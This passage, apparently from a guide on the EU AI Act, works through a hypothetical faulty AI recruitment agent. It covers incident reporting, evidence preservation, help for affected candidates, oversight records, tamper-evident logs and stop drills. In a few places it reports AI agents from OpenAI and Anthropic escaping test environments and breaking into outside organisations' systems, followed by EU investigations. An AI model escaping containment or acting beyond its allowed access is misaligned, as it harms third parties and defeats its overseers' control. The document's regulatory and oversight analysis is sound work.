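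The report goes to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes an exception for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These providers report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A deployer from outside the provider's group still deals with the national authority. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur is still preparing its market surveillance for Annex III uses, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. An employer should find out which authority to report to before an incident occurs.

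The AI Office also receives reports about the most capable general-purpose models themselves, under a separate duty in Article 55. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office.

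### Correcting the fault without destroying evidence

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system out of use at existing customers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authority.

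The software company could correct the problem fastest by reinstalling the previous version for every customer, but this could erase the evidence. After a serious incident, Article 73(6) forbids the provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that may affect later findings about the cause, unless it has informed the authorities first. The European Commission's draft would apply this to any change that could impair the authorities' assessment, such as software updates, changed settings and modified log files.

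Suspension removes most of the conflict, because an agent without working credentials can't harm anyone while the company copies the faulty version, its settings and its logs and informs the authority. The company can then reinstall the old version. Employers need to be careful too, because deleting the agent's account along with its token might delete the account's history. The deputy's test at 10:48 was harmless in this respect, since it changed only a copy of a CV.

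### Other reports that the same event can require

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things. The faulty update requires no breach notice because an unfair score is not a breach, but the theft of the agent's e-mail token might require one. Companies in certain sectors also have duties under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, or DORA, its regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms.

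| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the data | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours to the data protection authority; without undue delay to people at high risk |
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and one more month for the final report |
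| DORA | Financial firms | A major computer-related incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally no more than 24 hours after noticing it; further reports follow |

Suppose the employer is a hospital group covered by NIS2, and it discovers at 17:00 on a Monday that a thief has copied the applicant database and disrupted its services. The early warning is due by 17:00 on Tuesday, and the GDPR notice and the fuller NIS2 notice by 17:00 on Thursday. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR limit to 96 hours, so the current text needs checking.)

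A provider that reports an incident under another law may still have to report it under the AI Act. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties, Article 73(9) limits its AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission applies this to banks under DORA. In its example, a bank's credit model uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods, which would require an AI Act report. A computer failure at the same bank would need only the DORA report.

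### Finding and helping the people affected

The search for affected candidates has to start from when the update was installed, not from the first warning at 10:00. By the time the deputy stopped the agent, it had scored about 23 applications with the faulty version. Four rejections had reached candidates, and the software had cancelled another eleven. The employer should treat all of these scores as unreliable, including the high ones, because the fault also ranked people without career breaks too high.

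After a longer fault, the employer would have to decide which applications to re-read first. Re-reading a full week's 350 proposed rejections would take more than 23 hours. Re-reading the applications from the week's 125 applicants with career breaks would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so it makes sense to start with those. A sample of the others would show whether the update had caused a second fault.

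A recruiter who hasn't seen the agent's score should reassess the application from the woman with the two-year break, and the employer should keep the vacancy open until that's done. If the job has gone to someone else, the employer can't reverse the decision, though she may have a claim under national equality law. Candidates who were invited to interview because of the fault should keep their invitations, since they did nothing wrong and a few extra interviews would do less harm than disappointing a second group of people.

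The employer may also want to know whether the fault affected people of different ethnic origins or with disabilities. The GDPR gives special protection to such information. The European Parliament and Council now allow deployers to process it to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The employer must restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Gender is not a specially protected category, so comparing men and women needs only an ordinary legal basis.

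The AI Act requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but it doesn't expressly require deployers to tell them afterwards that the system was faulty. The GDPR's duty to notify individuals covers only data breaches. The woman might therefore never learn why she was turned down. She can't challenge a mistake she doesn't know about, so the employer should write to her anyway, say that an error affected her application and tell her what happens next.

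If she asks, Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to fully automated decisions, so the right still applies when a recruiter approves the decision.

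A useful answer would tell her that the agent counted her two-year break as missing experience and proposed rejecting her for that reason, and that a recruiter approved the rejection. A letter that mentions only "a range of factors" would not be clear or meaningful, though an employer's lawyers may prefer it because a fuller explanation could support a discrimination claim. Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the GDPR's right of access (C-203/22), that a person facing an automated decision is entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

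She can also turn to a national equality body. When an authority receives a report of a serious incident involving fundamental rights, it must inform the bodies that protect those rights. They can request the documents they need through the authority.

### Conditions for giving the agent its access back

Article 26(5) doesn't specify when a suspension may end, but it can reasonably be read as letting the employer resume use once it no longer has reason to think the system presents a risk. The employer doesn't need the authority's permission unless the authority has ordered a measure. After a report of a serious incident, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, so it would be unwise to restart the agent before then without asking the authority.

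The employer first needs a testable cause that explains the evidence, such as "the update counts months without a job as missing experience" rather than "the update was faulty". The testers could repeat the deputy's one-CV experiment with 50 CVs, comparing each CV's score with that of a copy in which the career break is closed. If the differences within pairs typically vary by 0.05, chance alone would move their average by only about 0.05/√50 ≈ 0.007, so a remaining penalty of 0.02 would stand out. The testers should also rerun older tests to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The software company can help, but it shouldn't be the only tester because it wants its customer back.

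If the incident showed that the agent had more access than it needed, the new credentials should permit less than the old ones. The employer can also issue them in stages. For the first few days, the agent could read and score applications while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. The employer would then compare the scores with the recruiters' decisions before issuing the credential for sending approved messages.

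A trial period has to be long enough to reveal a fault that survived the tests. About 25 applicants a day have a career break. If a share r of them still receive unfair scores, the chance of finding none among n applicants is (1 − r)ⁿ. After one day with none found, r could still be as high as 11%; above that, such a result would have less than a 5% chance. After ten such days, with 250 applicants, the limit falls to 1.2%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the unfair scores, which is plausible given how people perform in experiments, the limit is about 2.4%. The recruiter already reviews about 18 of the 25 applications because they end in proposed rejections, so checking the other seven or eight adds only half an hour a day.

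The head of recruitment, who wants the agent back, should not approve the restart alone. The five-state procedure also requires IT security to agree, which is a good safeguard after a theft, but IT security has no particular expertise in fair hiring. After this fault, the employer should also require the agreement of someone with that expertise, such as an equality officer who doesn't report to the head of recruitment.

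### When a repair needs a new conformity assessment

A repair can require a new conformity assessment. This is a documented check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, which the provider must carry out before selling the system. Article 43(4) requires the provider to repeat it after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that such a change may require a new assessment.

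| Repair | Is it likely to be a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Reinstalling the previous version | No, if the provider has already assessed that version |
| Correcting how the agent reads employment dates | Probably not, if the provider planned for such corrections |
| Issuing narrower credentials | Probably not, if the agent still works as described |
| Replacing the language model | Probably, unless the initial assessment covered the replacement |
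| Removing the recruiter's approval to clear the backlog | Probably, because it weakens human oversight |

The definition is awkward for repairs, because a correction that restores compliance also literally "affects" it. It would be odd if the law discouraged providers from fixing discrimination, so the better reading is that "affects" refers to changes that put compliance in doubt. The faulty update may itself have been a substantial modification if the software company had not foreseen a new way of counting experience. If it was, the agent needed a new assessment before it scored anyone.

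The provider of a recruitment system carries out the assessment itself, so a new one may take days or weeks of work but doesn't have to wait for an outside body. An employer that makes the modification becomes the new provider and has to do the assessment.

The transitional rule exempts older agents from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council extend this exemption to later customers if the provider lawfully supplied the first unit of that type and model before the rules began to apply. A thorough repair, such as replacing the language model, could end the exemption, but a small patch probably would not. Providers therefore have a reason to choose the patch even when the thorough repair would be safer for candidates.

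## The evidence a regulator would expect

Whichever repair the software company chooses, an authority may ask it and the employer to prove that people had the recruitment agent under control. The AI Act requires many relevant documents but no single report on human oversight, so the two companies would have to assemble the proof themselves, partly from records that none of its articles mention.

### Four claims and their documents

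A firm that says its oversight is effective makes four claims: the provider designed oversight into the system, the deployer assigned capable people, those people used their powers, and they caught errors. Evidence for one claim may be worthless for another. For example, a manual can prove that the agent has a stop button, but not that the recruiter on duty had permission to press it.

| Claim | Documents that support it | Legal basis | Who has them |
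|---|---|---|---|
| The provider designed oversight in | Technical documentation; instructions for use | Article 11 and Annex IV; Article 13 | Provider |
| The deployer assigned capable people | Duty rota, training records, written authority to stop the agent; a fundamental-rights impact assessment where required | Articles 26(2) and 27 | Deployer |
| People used their powers | Automatic logs; records of approvals, warnings and stops | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Both |
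| Oversight caught errors | Monitoring plan and its results; tests of reviewers; stop drills | Article 72 and Annex IV | Provider, with data from the deployer |

An employer can hardly show that it assigned competent people without showing who was on duty and what training they had. It therefore needs something like rotas, escalation records or tests of reviewers, even though the Act doesn't mention them.

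Annex IV requires the provider to assess which oversight measures the system needs and to include dated and signed test reports. For the recruitment agent, the documentation should explain why rejections wait for approval while changes to the ranking don't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, lets small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

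A fundamental-rights impact assessment, written before a system is first used, describes whom the system could harm and how. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, from private firms that provide public services, and from deployers that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital would need one for the recruitment agent, but an ordinary private employer would not. The assessment must also describe how the deployer carries out human oversight and what it will do if that harm occurs. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky processing of personal data. The private employer will probably need a data protection assessment anyway, and could describe its recruiters' role there.

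Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer follow the system's operation. They record what the software does, so they won't show that a recruiter read a printed CV. If the employer wants proof of a review, the recruiter has to do the review in the software.

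The Act provides the least guidance on evidence of whether oversight caught errors. Article 72, which Springlex's page on post-market monitoring reproduces, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14. The monitoring plan should therefore cover whether people still notice the agent's faults, although Article 72 doesn't include this expressly. Most of the data would have to come from employers, and Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant". A contract could be more specific, for example by requiring a weekly count of the rejections that recruiters overturned. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the rules start to apply to recruitment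 systems.

### How long to keep the records

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the July 2026 text of Article 16, confirms that providers must keep both this documentation and any logs they control. Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6), as Springlex shows, sets the same minimum for deployers.

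In six months of five-day weeks, the recruitment agent would produce about 260,000 log entries on 13,000 applications. At two kilobytes each, they would take up around half a gigabyte, so privacy is a better reason to delete them than the cost of storage.

Six months is only the minimum, since the retention period has to suit the system's purpose. If the woman with the two-year career break complained to an equality body seven months after her rejection, an employer that deleted everything after six months could no longer show what the recruiter saw. It would be safer to keep the records of every incident and dispute until the case is closed, and to delete the rest on schedule.

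The phrase "under their control" also matters when the software company hosts the agent, because that company then holds most of the agent's logs, while the employer holds the mail server's list of sent messages. An employer that changes supplier could suddenly lose access to the agent's logs, so the contract should let it export them first.

### What an authority can demand

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, a provider must answer a reasoned request with all the information needed to demonstrate compliance, in a language the authority can easily understand. It must also give access to the automatic logs it controls. Article 21 covers only providers, but Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate with authorities, and the general power to demand documents under EU product law also applies to deployers.

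Article 74 also gives market surveillance authorities access to the data the provider used for training and testing. They can obtain source code only on two conditions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The code must be necessary to assess the system's compliance, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Source code might not explain the faulty update. It would show whether a programmer had written a rule that counts months without a job as missing experience. But if the behaviour came from a new language model, the authority would learn more by repeating the deputy's test with pairs of CVs. Article 74(5), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets authorities remotely exercise their powers to make unannounced inspections and to acquire samples of a product, under a cover identity if necessary, and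 reverse-engineer them. An authority could presumably open a customer account with the software company and submit invented applicants.

A provider whose system falls short of Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Digital Omnibus extends this to small mid-caps. A software company with 150 employees and a turnover of €40 million would therefore pay at most €1.2 million for inadequate oversight and €400,000 for a misleading answer.

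The list of breaches that carry the 3% fine doesn't include Article 27, so the penalty for a missing impact assessment depends on national law. But the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Where it is the supervisor, the European Union allows fines at the 3% level for a breach of any applicable provision, listed or not.

The AI Office can begin with a "simple request", which the company doesn't have to answer, although any answer must be correct and not misleading. It can also demand the information by formal decision, question staff during an inspection, and order a company to retain documents. If the company doesn't comply with a formal decision, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is €50,000 a day for a company that turns over €365 million a year. Its powers generally expire five years after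 an infringement ends. A provider that deletes its logs after six months could lack the evidence to defend itself for most of that period.

### The record of one escalation

Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For a recruitment agent, the fields of an escalation record are an engineering choice. The table fills in those fields for the deputy's decision at 10:50 and adds a version number and test times to the invented incident.

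| Field | What it allows an investigator to check | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Why the case reached a person | Average score 0.08 below last month's after 12 applications |
| Agent and model version | Whether testers can reproduce the fault | Agent version 4.2, installed overnight; same language model as before |
| Permissions held | What harm the agent could still do | Until 10:30, all normal permissions, with rejections waiting for approval; after that, only reading, scoring and acknowledgements |
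| Reviewer | Whether the person was competent and had authority | Deputy recruiter, trained on this agent, authorised to stop it alone |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the decision had a proper basis | The warning and the five lowest-scoring CVs, of which the deputy opened three |
| Options open | Whether the reviewer had a real choice | Keep the restriction, ask the head of recruitment to lift it, or stop the agent |
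| Decision | What the reviewer did | Stop the agent; the software cancelled eleven proposed rejections |
| Reason | Whether the decision followed from the evidence | "It counts a career break as missing experience. Closing the gap in a test copy raised the score from 0.41 to 0.72." |
| Times | How long each step took | Warning sent 10:00, restricted 10:30, warning opened 10:34, agent stopped 10:50 |
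| When the credential stopped working | How long the agent could still act | E-mail token suspended 10:50, test request refused 10:51; token revoked 11:40, second test refused 11:42 |

The options need to be recorded at the moment of the decision because they can change. At 10:00 the warning included the option "restrict now", but by the time the deputy opened it, the software had restricted the agent, and only someone more senior could lift the restriction.

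The last field should contain the time at which the mail server refused the token, not the time of the order. The software should fill in all the times automatically. It should also prompt for the reason before it carries out the decision, or straight afterwards in an emergency, because people who write their reasons a week later know how the case turned out.

An authority that saw only this record would conclude that oversight had worked well. To see the failure, it would need the recruiter's approvals from 09:30 to 09:46. Each approval needs a shorter record showing the agent's proposal, the CV on the screen, the decision and the time spent. AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, recommends that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took.

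### The Spanish guide, the draft standards and a research mapping

AESIA's guide lists 32 documents that can help prove compliance with Article 14. Twenty are for the provider, eleven for the deployer and one for both. The shared one concerns biometric identification, so the recruitment agent would need 31. Most of the list covers the Act's other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity, and the screens the deployer can use to monitor them.

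None of the documents on the list reports results. AESIA proposes testing for over-reliance on a machine with a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether people notice. But the matching document is a manual that describes the mode and doesn't include the overseers' scores. The employer could collect every document on the list without knowing whether its recruiters notice errors.

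The guide would allow forced errors only in test environments, because they could cause a real error in live operation. That conflicts with planting invented applicants in the recruiter's normal queue. Because an invented applicant is not a real person, the danger is smaller than in AESIA's example of an insulin pump that proposes a wrong dose. An employer that prefers to follow the guide can test recruiters in a copy of the system, but the recruiters will know it's a test and will probably be more careful than usual.

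In its guide, AESIA clearly interprets Article 14(3) as requiring the deployer to implement the oversight measures the provider gives it, though Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this reading. The guide isn't binding, but a Spanish employer would be unwise to ignore its supervisory agency's interpretation. AESIA dated this version 10 December 2025 and planned to update it after the adoption of the Digital Omnibus.

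Two draft standards cover logging. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 contains the international technical specification, and that prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. By early June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was open for comment. Only prEN 18229-1 is meant to create a legal presumption of conformity, so a firm that followed ISO/IEC 24970 alone would have good logs without that presumption.

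The headings of CEN and CENELEC's May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 follow the purposes of Article 12. There are events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that indicate a possible substantial modification, events for the provider's monitoring and events that help the deployer. Other headings cover retention, log protection and privacy. "Natural persons involved in review" appears as a heading only in the part on remote biometric identification. Records of a recruiter's decisions could still fall under the events that help the deployer, but an employer shouldn't assume that a system built to this standard will keep them. (The draft standard on oversight itself is a separate document.)

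In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) move from documents to verification by dividing the Act's requirements into eleven groups and assigning methods to each. Each method is either a control, which checks that a process or safeguard exists, or a test, which measures how something performs. The mapping also records whether a method applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

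The mapping lists seven methods for human oversight, all of them controls. Two are confirming that an operator can take over at any time and ensuring that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. Three others concern users' consent, preferences and freedom to opt out, which are of little help to a job applicant who never uses the agent. Another control, assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, could well be done as an experiment, but the mapping doesn't require one. Robustness gets five tests, including stress tests and attacks by friendly hackers. Buscemi and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive, but an auditor who used it as it stands would test how the software behaves under pressure without testing how well the recruiter oversees it.

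### Checklist or experiment?

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. With a checklist, an auditor ticks off items such as "There is a stop button" or "The human oversight person has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust". In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers count how many wrong outputs the overseers detect and correct.

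An auditor can apply the same inexpensive checklist to a hundred firms, but a firm can pass it even when oversight has failed. At 09:46 in the invented incident, the employer could have met every requirement on the list, since it had trained the recruiter, warned about automation bias and installed a stop button. Yet the recruiter had just approved an unfair rejection. A longer list would not solve the problem, because an auditor could keep adding items on skills, working hours and screen design indefinitely. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a firm could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

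An experiment can directly measure whether a recruiter catches errors, but a convincing one takes time. Suppose the authority wants evidence that a recruiter catches more than 80% of clear errors. If the test contains 14 wrong rejections, the recruiter has to catch all of them to pass. Someone who catches exactly 80% of errors would do so by luck 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044), but a good recruiter who catches 90% would pass only 23% of the time. With 100 wrong rejections, the pass mark falls to 87% and the good recruiter passes about 88% of the time. Adding 300 sound rejections, so that nobody can pass by objecting to everything, brings the test to 400 cases, which take 26 hours and 40 minutes at four minutes each.

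That is more than three working days for one recruiter, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it after every update or change of staff. The results may not transfer between employers, because vacancies and working conditions differ. Langer and colleagues think reliable conclusions may often require several studies and people trained to run them. They worry about small businesses, which already struggle to work out what the law requires.

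Experiments are also limited because the researchers must know the right answer. A misread date is clearly an error, but two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether an applicant with a two-year break is good enough for an interview, and fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. A test made up of clear errors will therefore overstate how well people catch disputed ones.

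Langer and colleagues mention the option of starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the results are unclear. That seems the wrong trigger for an agent that rejects job applicants, because a checklist can give a clear result even when oversight is poor. It makes more sense to require experiments for the few actions that can seriously harm someone and to use checklists for the rest. Before selling the agent, the software company could run one large test with recruiters from several customers and include the report in its technical documentation. Each employer would then need only a short test to check whether its own recruiters do much worse.

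### Drills that begin with a fault

A drill in which someone orders a stop at a set time measures only how quickly the systems carry out the order. In the invented incident, that was the fastest step. The agent ran with the fault for 60 minutes before the software sent a warning. Another 34 minutes passed before anyone opened it, and the deputy took 16 more to reach a decision. The mail server refused the token about a minute later. Opening the warning within ten minutes would have saved at least 24 minutes, compared with seconds for a faster server.

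A drill should therefore sometimes begin with a hidden fault. Buscemi and colleagues include one such method, chaos engineering, in which testers deliberately cause controlled failures in an environment that resembles the live one. They list it under robustness, but it suits oversight just as well. In a copy of the recruitment system, testers could make the agent misread dates, switch off the recruiter's phone notifications or disconnect the authorisation server. The drill report should state when the fault began, when the software raised a warning, when a person responded and when each receiving system refused the agent's credential. It should also list anything the stop left unfinished.

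Neither Article 14 nor AESIA's guide specifies how often to run these drills. Running one after every major update, and whenever new people take over the duty, would be reasonable. One successful drill is weak evidence, though. Even after ten drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Full logs and data minimisation

Logs are poor evidence if an employee can quietly change them after an incident. A common way to make tampering visible is to chain the entries together:

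hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new log entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the log up to the previous entry, and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. If someone later changed the time of the 09:46 approval, that entry's fingerprint and every later one would no longer match. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so the software should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation. If it does so every hour, an insider has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

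The chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the software recorded everything. To find missing entries, the employer has to compare the log with independent records. If the agent's log lists 25 e-mails in an hour and the mail server's log lists 26, one message bypassed the agent's logging.

Detailed logs also conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The AI Act doesn't override that principle. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR intact apart from two provisions, neither of which concerns logs. An organisation would struggle to justify copying the full CV into the log each time the agent opens it.

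For most actions, the log needs only the time, the type of action, the application number, the agent's version and the result. The CV can stay in the applicant database, with its fingerprint in the log to show which version the agent or the recruiter opened. For rejections and escalations, the employer should record the full context, including what was on the reviewer's screen. At 70 a day, rejections are 3.5% of the agent's actions. The employer should also record the full context for a small random sample of the other actions, because some faults occur in actions nobody thought to check. The deputy couldn't have learned from scores alone that the low-scoring candidates all had career breaks.

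Deleting personal data from a chained log would normally break the chain. The software can avoid this by keeping the personal details in a separate store and chaining only their fingerprints. It calculates each fingerprint with a random number, which it stores alongside the details. When the employer deletes the details and their random numbers, the chain still matches, and nobody can work out the details by guessing. The log should never contain credentials. An identifier is enough to show which token the agent used.

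The recruiters have privacy interests too. Recording how many seconds each one spends on every CV provides useful evidence of a real review, but it's also close surveillance of employees. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 2(11) leaves EU countries free to give workers more protection against employers' use of AI, so the rules will differ between countries. The employer could use individual times only in investigations and give managers only team averages.

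### When voluntary documents fall short

No authority has yet enforced Article 14 against a recruitment agent, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027. The nearest example comes from the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of the most capable models also had to answer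 questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing serious risks.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during the summer. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified this. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed in a speech that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies. It isn't clear whether the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were part of the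 August round.

Nobody has said publicly what the voluntary documents lacked, so the case sets no standard for how much evidence is enough. It does suggest that a company can't count on choosing its own evidence, because an authority that makes a formal request sets the questions and the deadline. The employer could prepare by asking someone outside the recruitment team to pick one rejected candidate at random and request the complete record. If staff need three weeks to find out which version of the agent scored that person, they would struggle to answer an authority.

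For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand access to the model itself as well as documents. Under European Union procedural rules, a decision demanding access must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit, and may set minimum speeds so that evaluators can run their tests properly.

It is also disputed whether the AI Act covers the two incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the companies' tests. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase most naturally describes a planned trial rather than an accidental escape from a closed test. A pilot of the recruitment agent with real applicants would be a planned trial, so the software company couldn't rely on the exemption and should keep oversight records from the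 first applicant.
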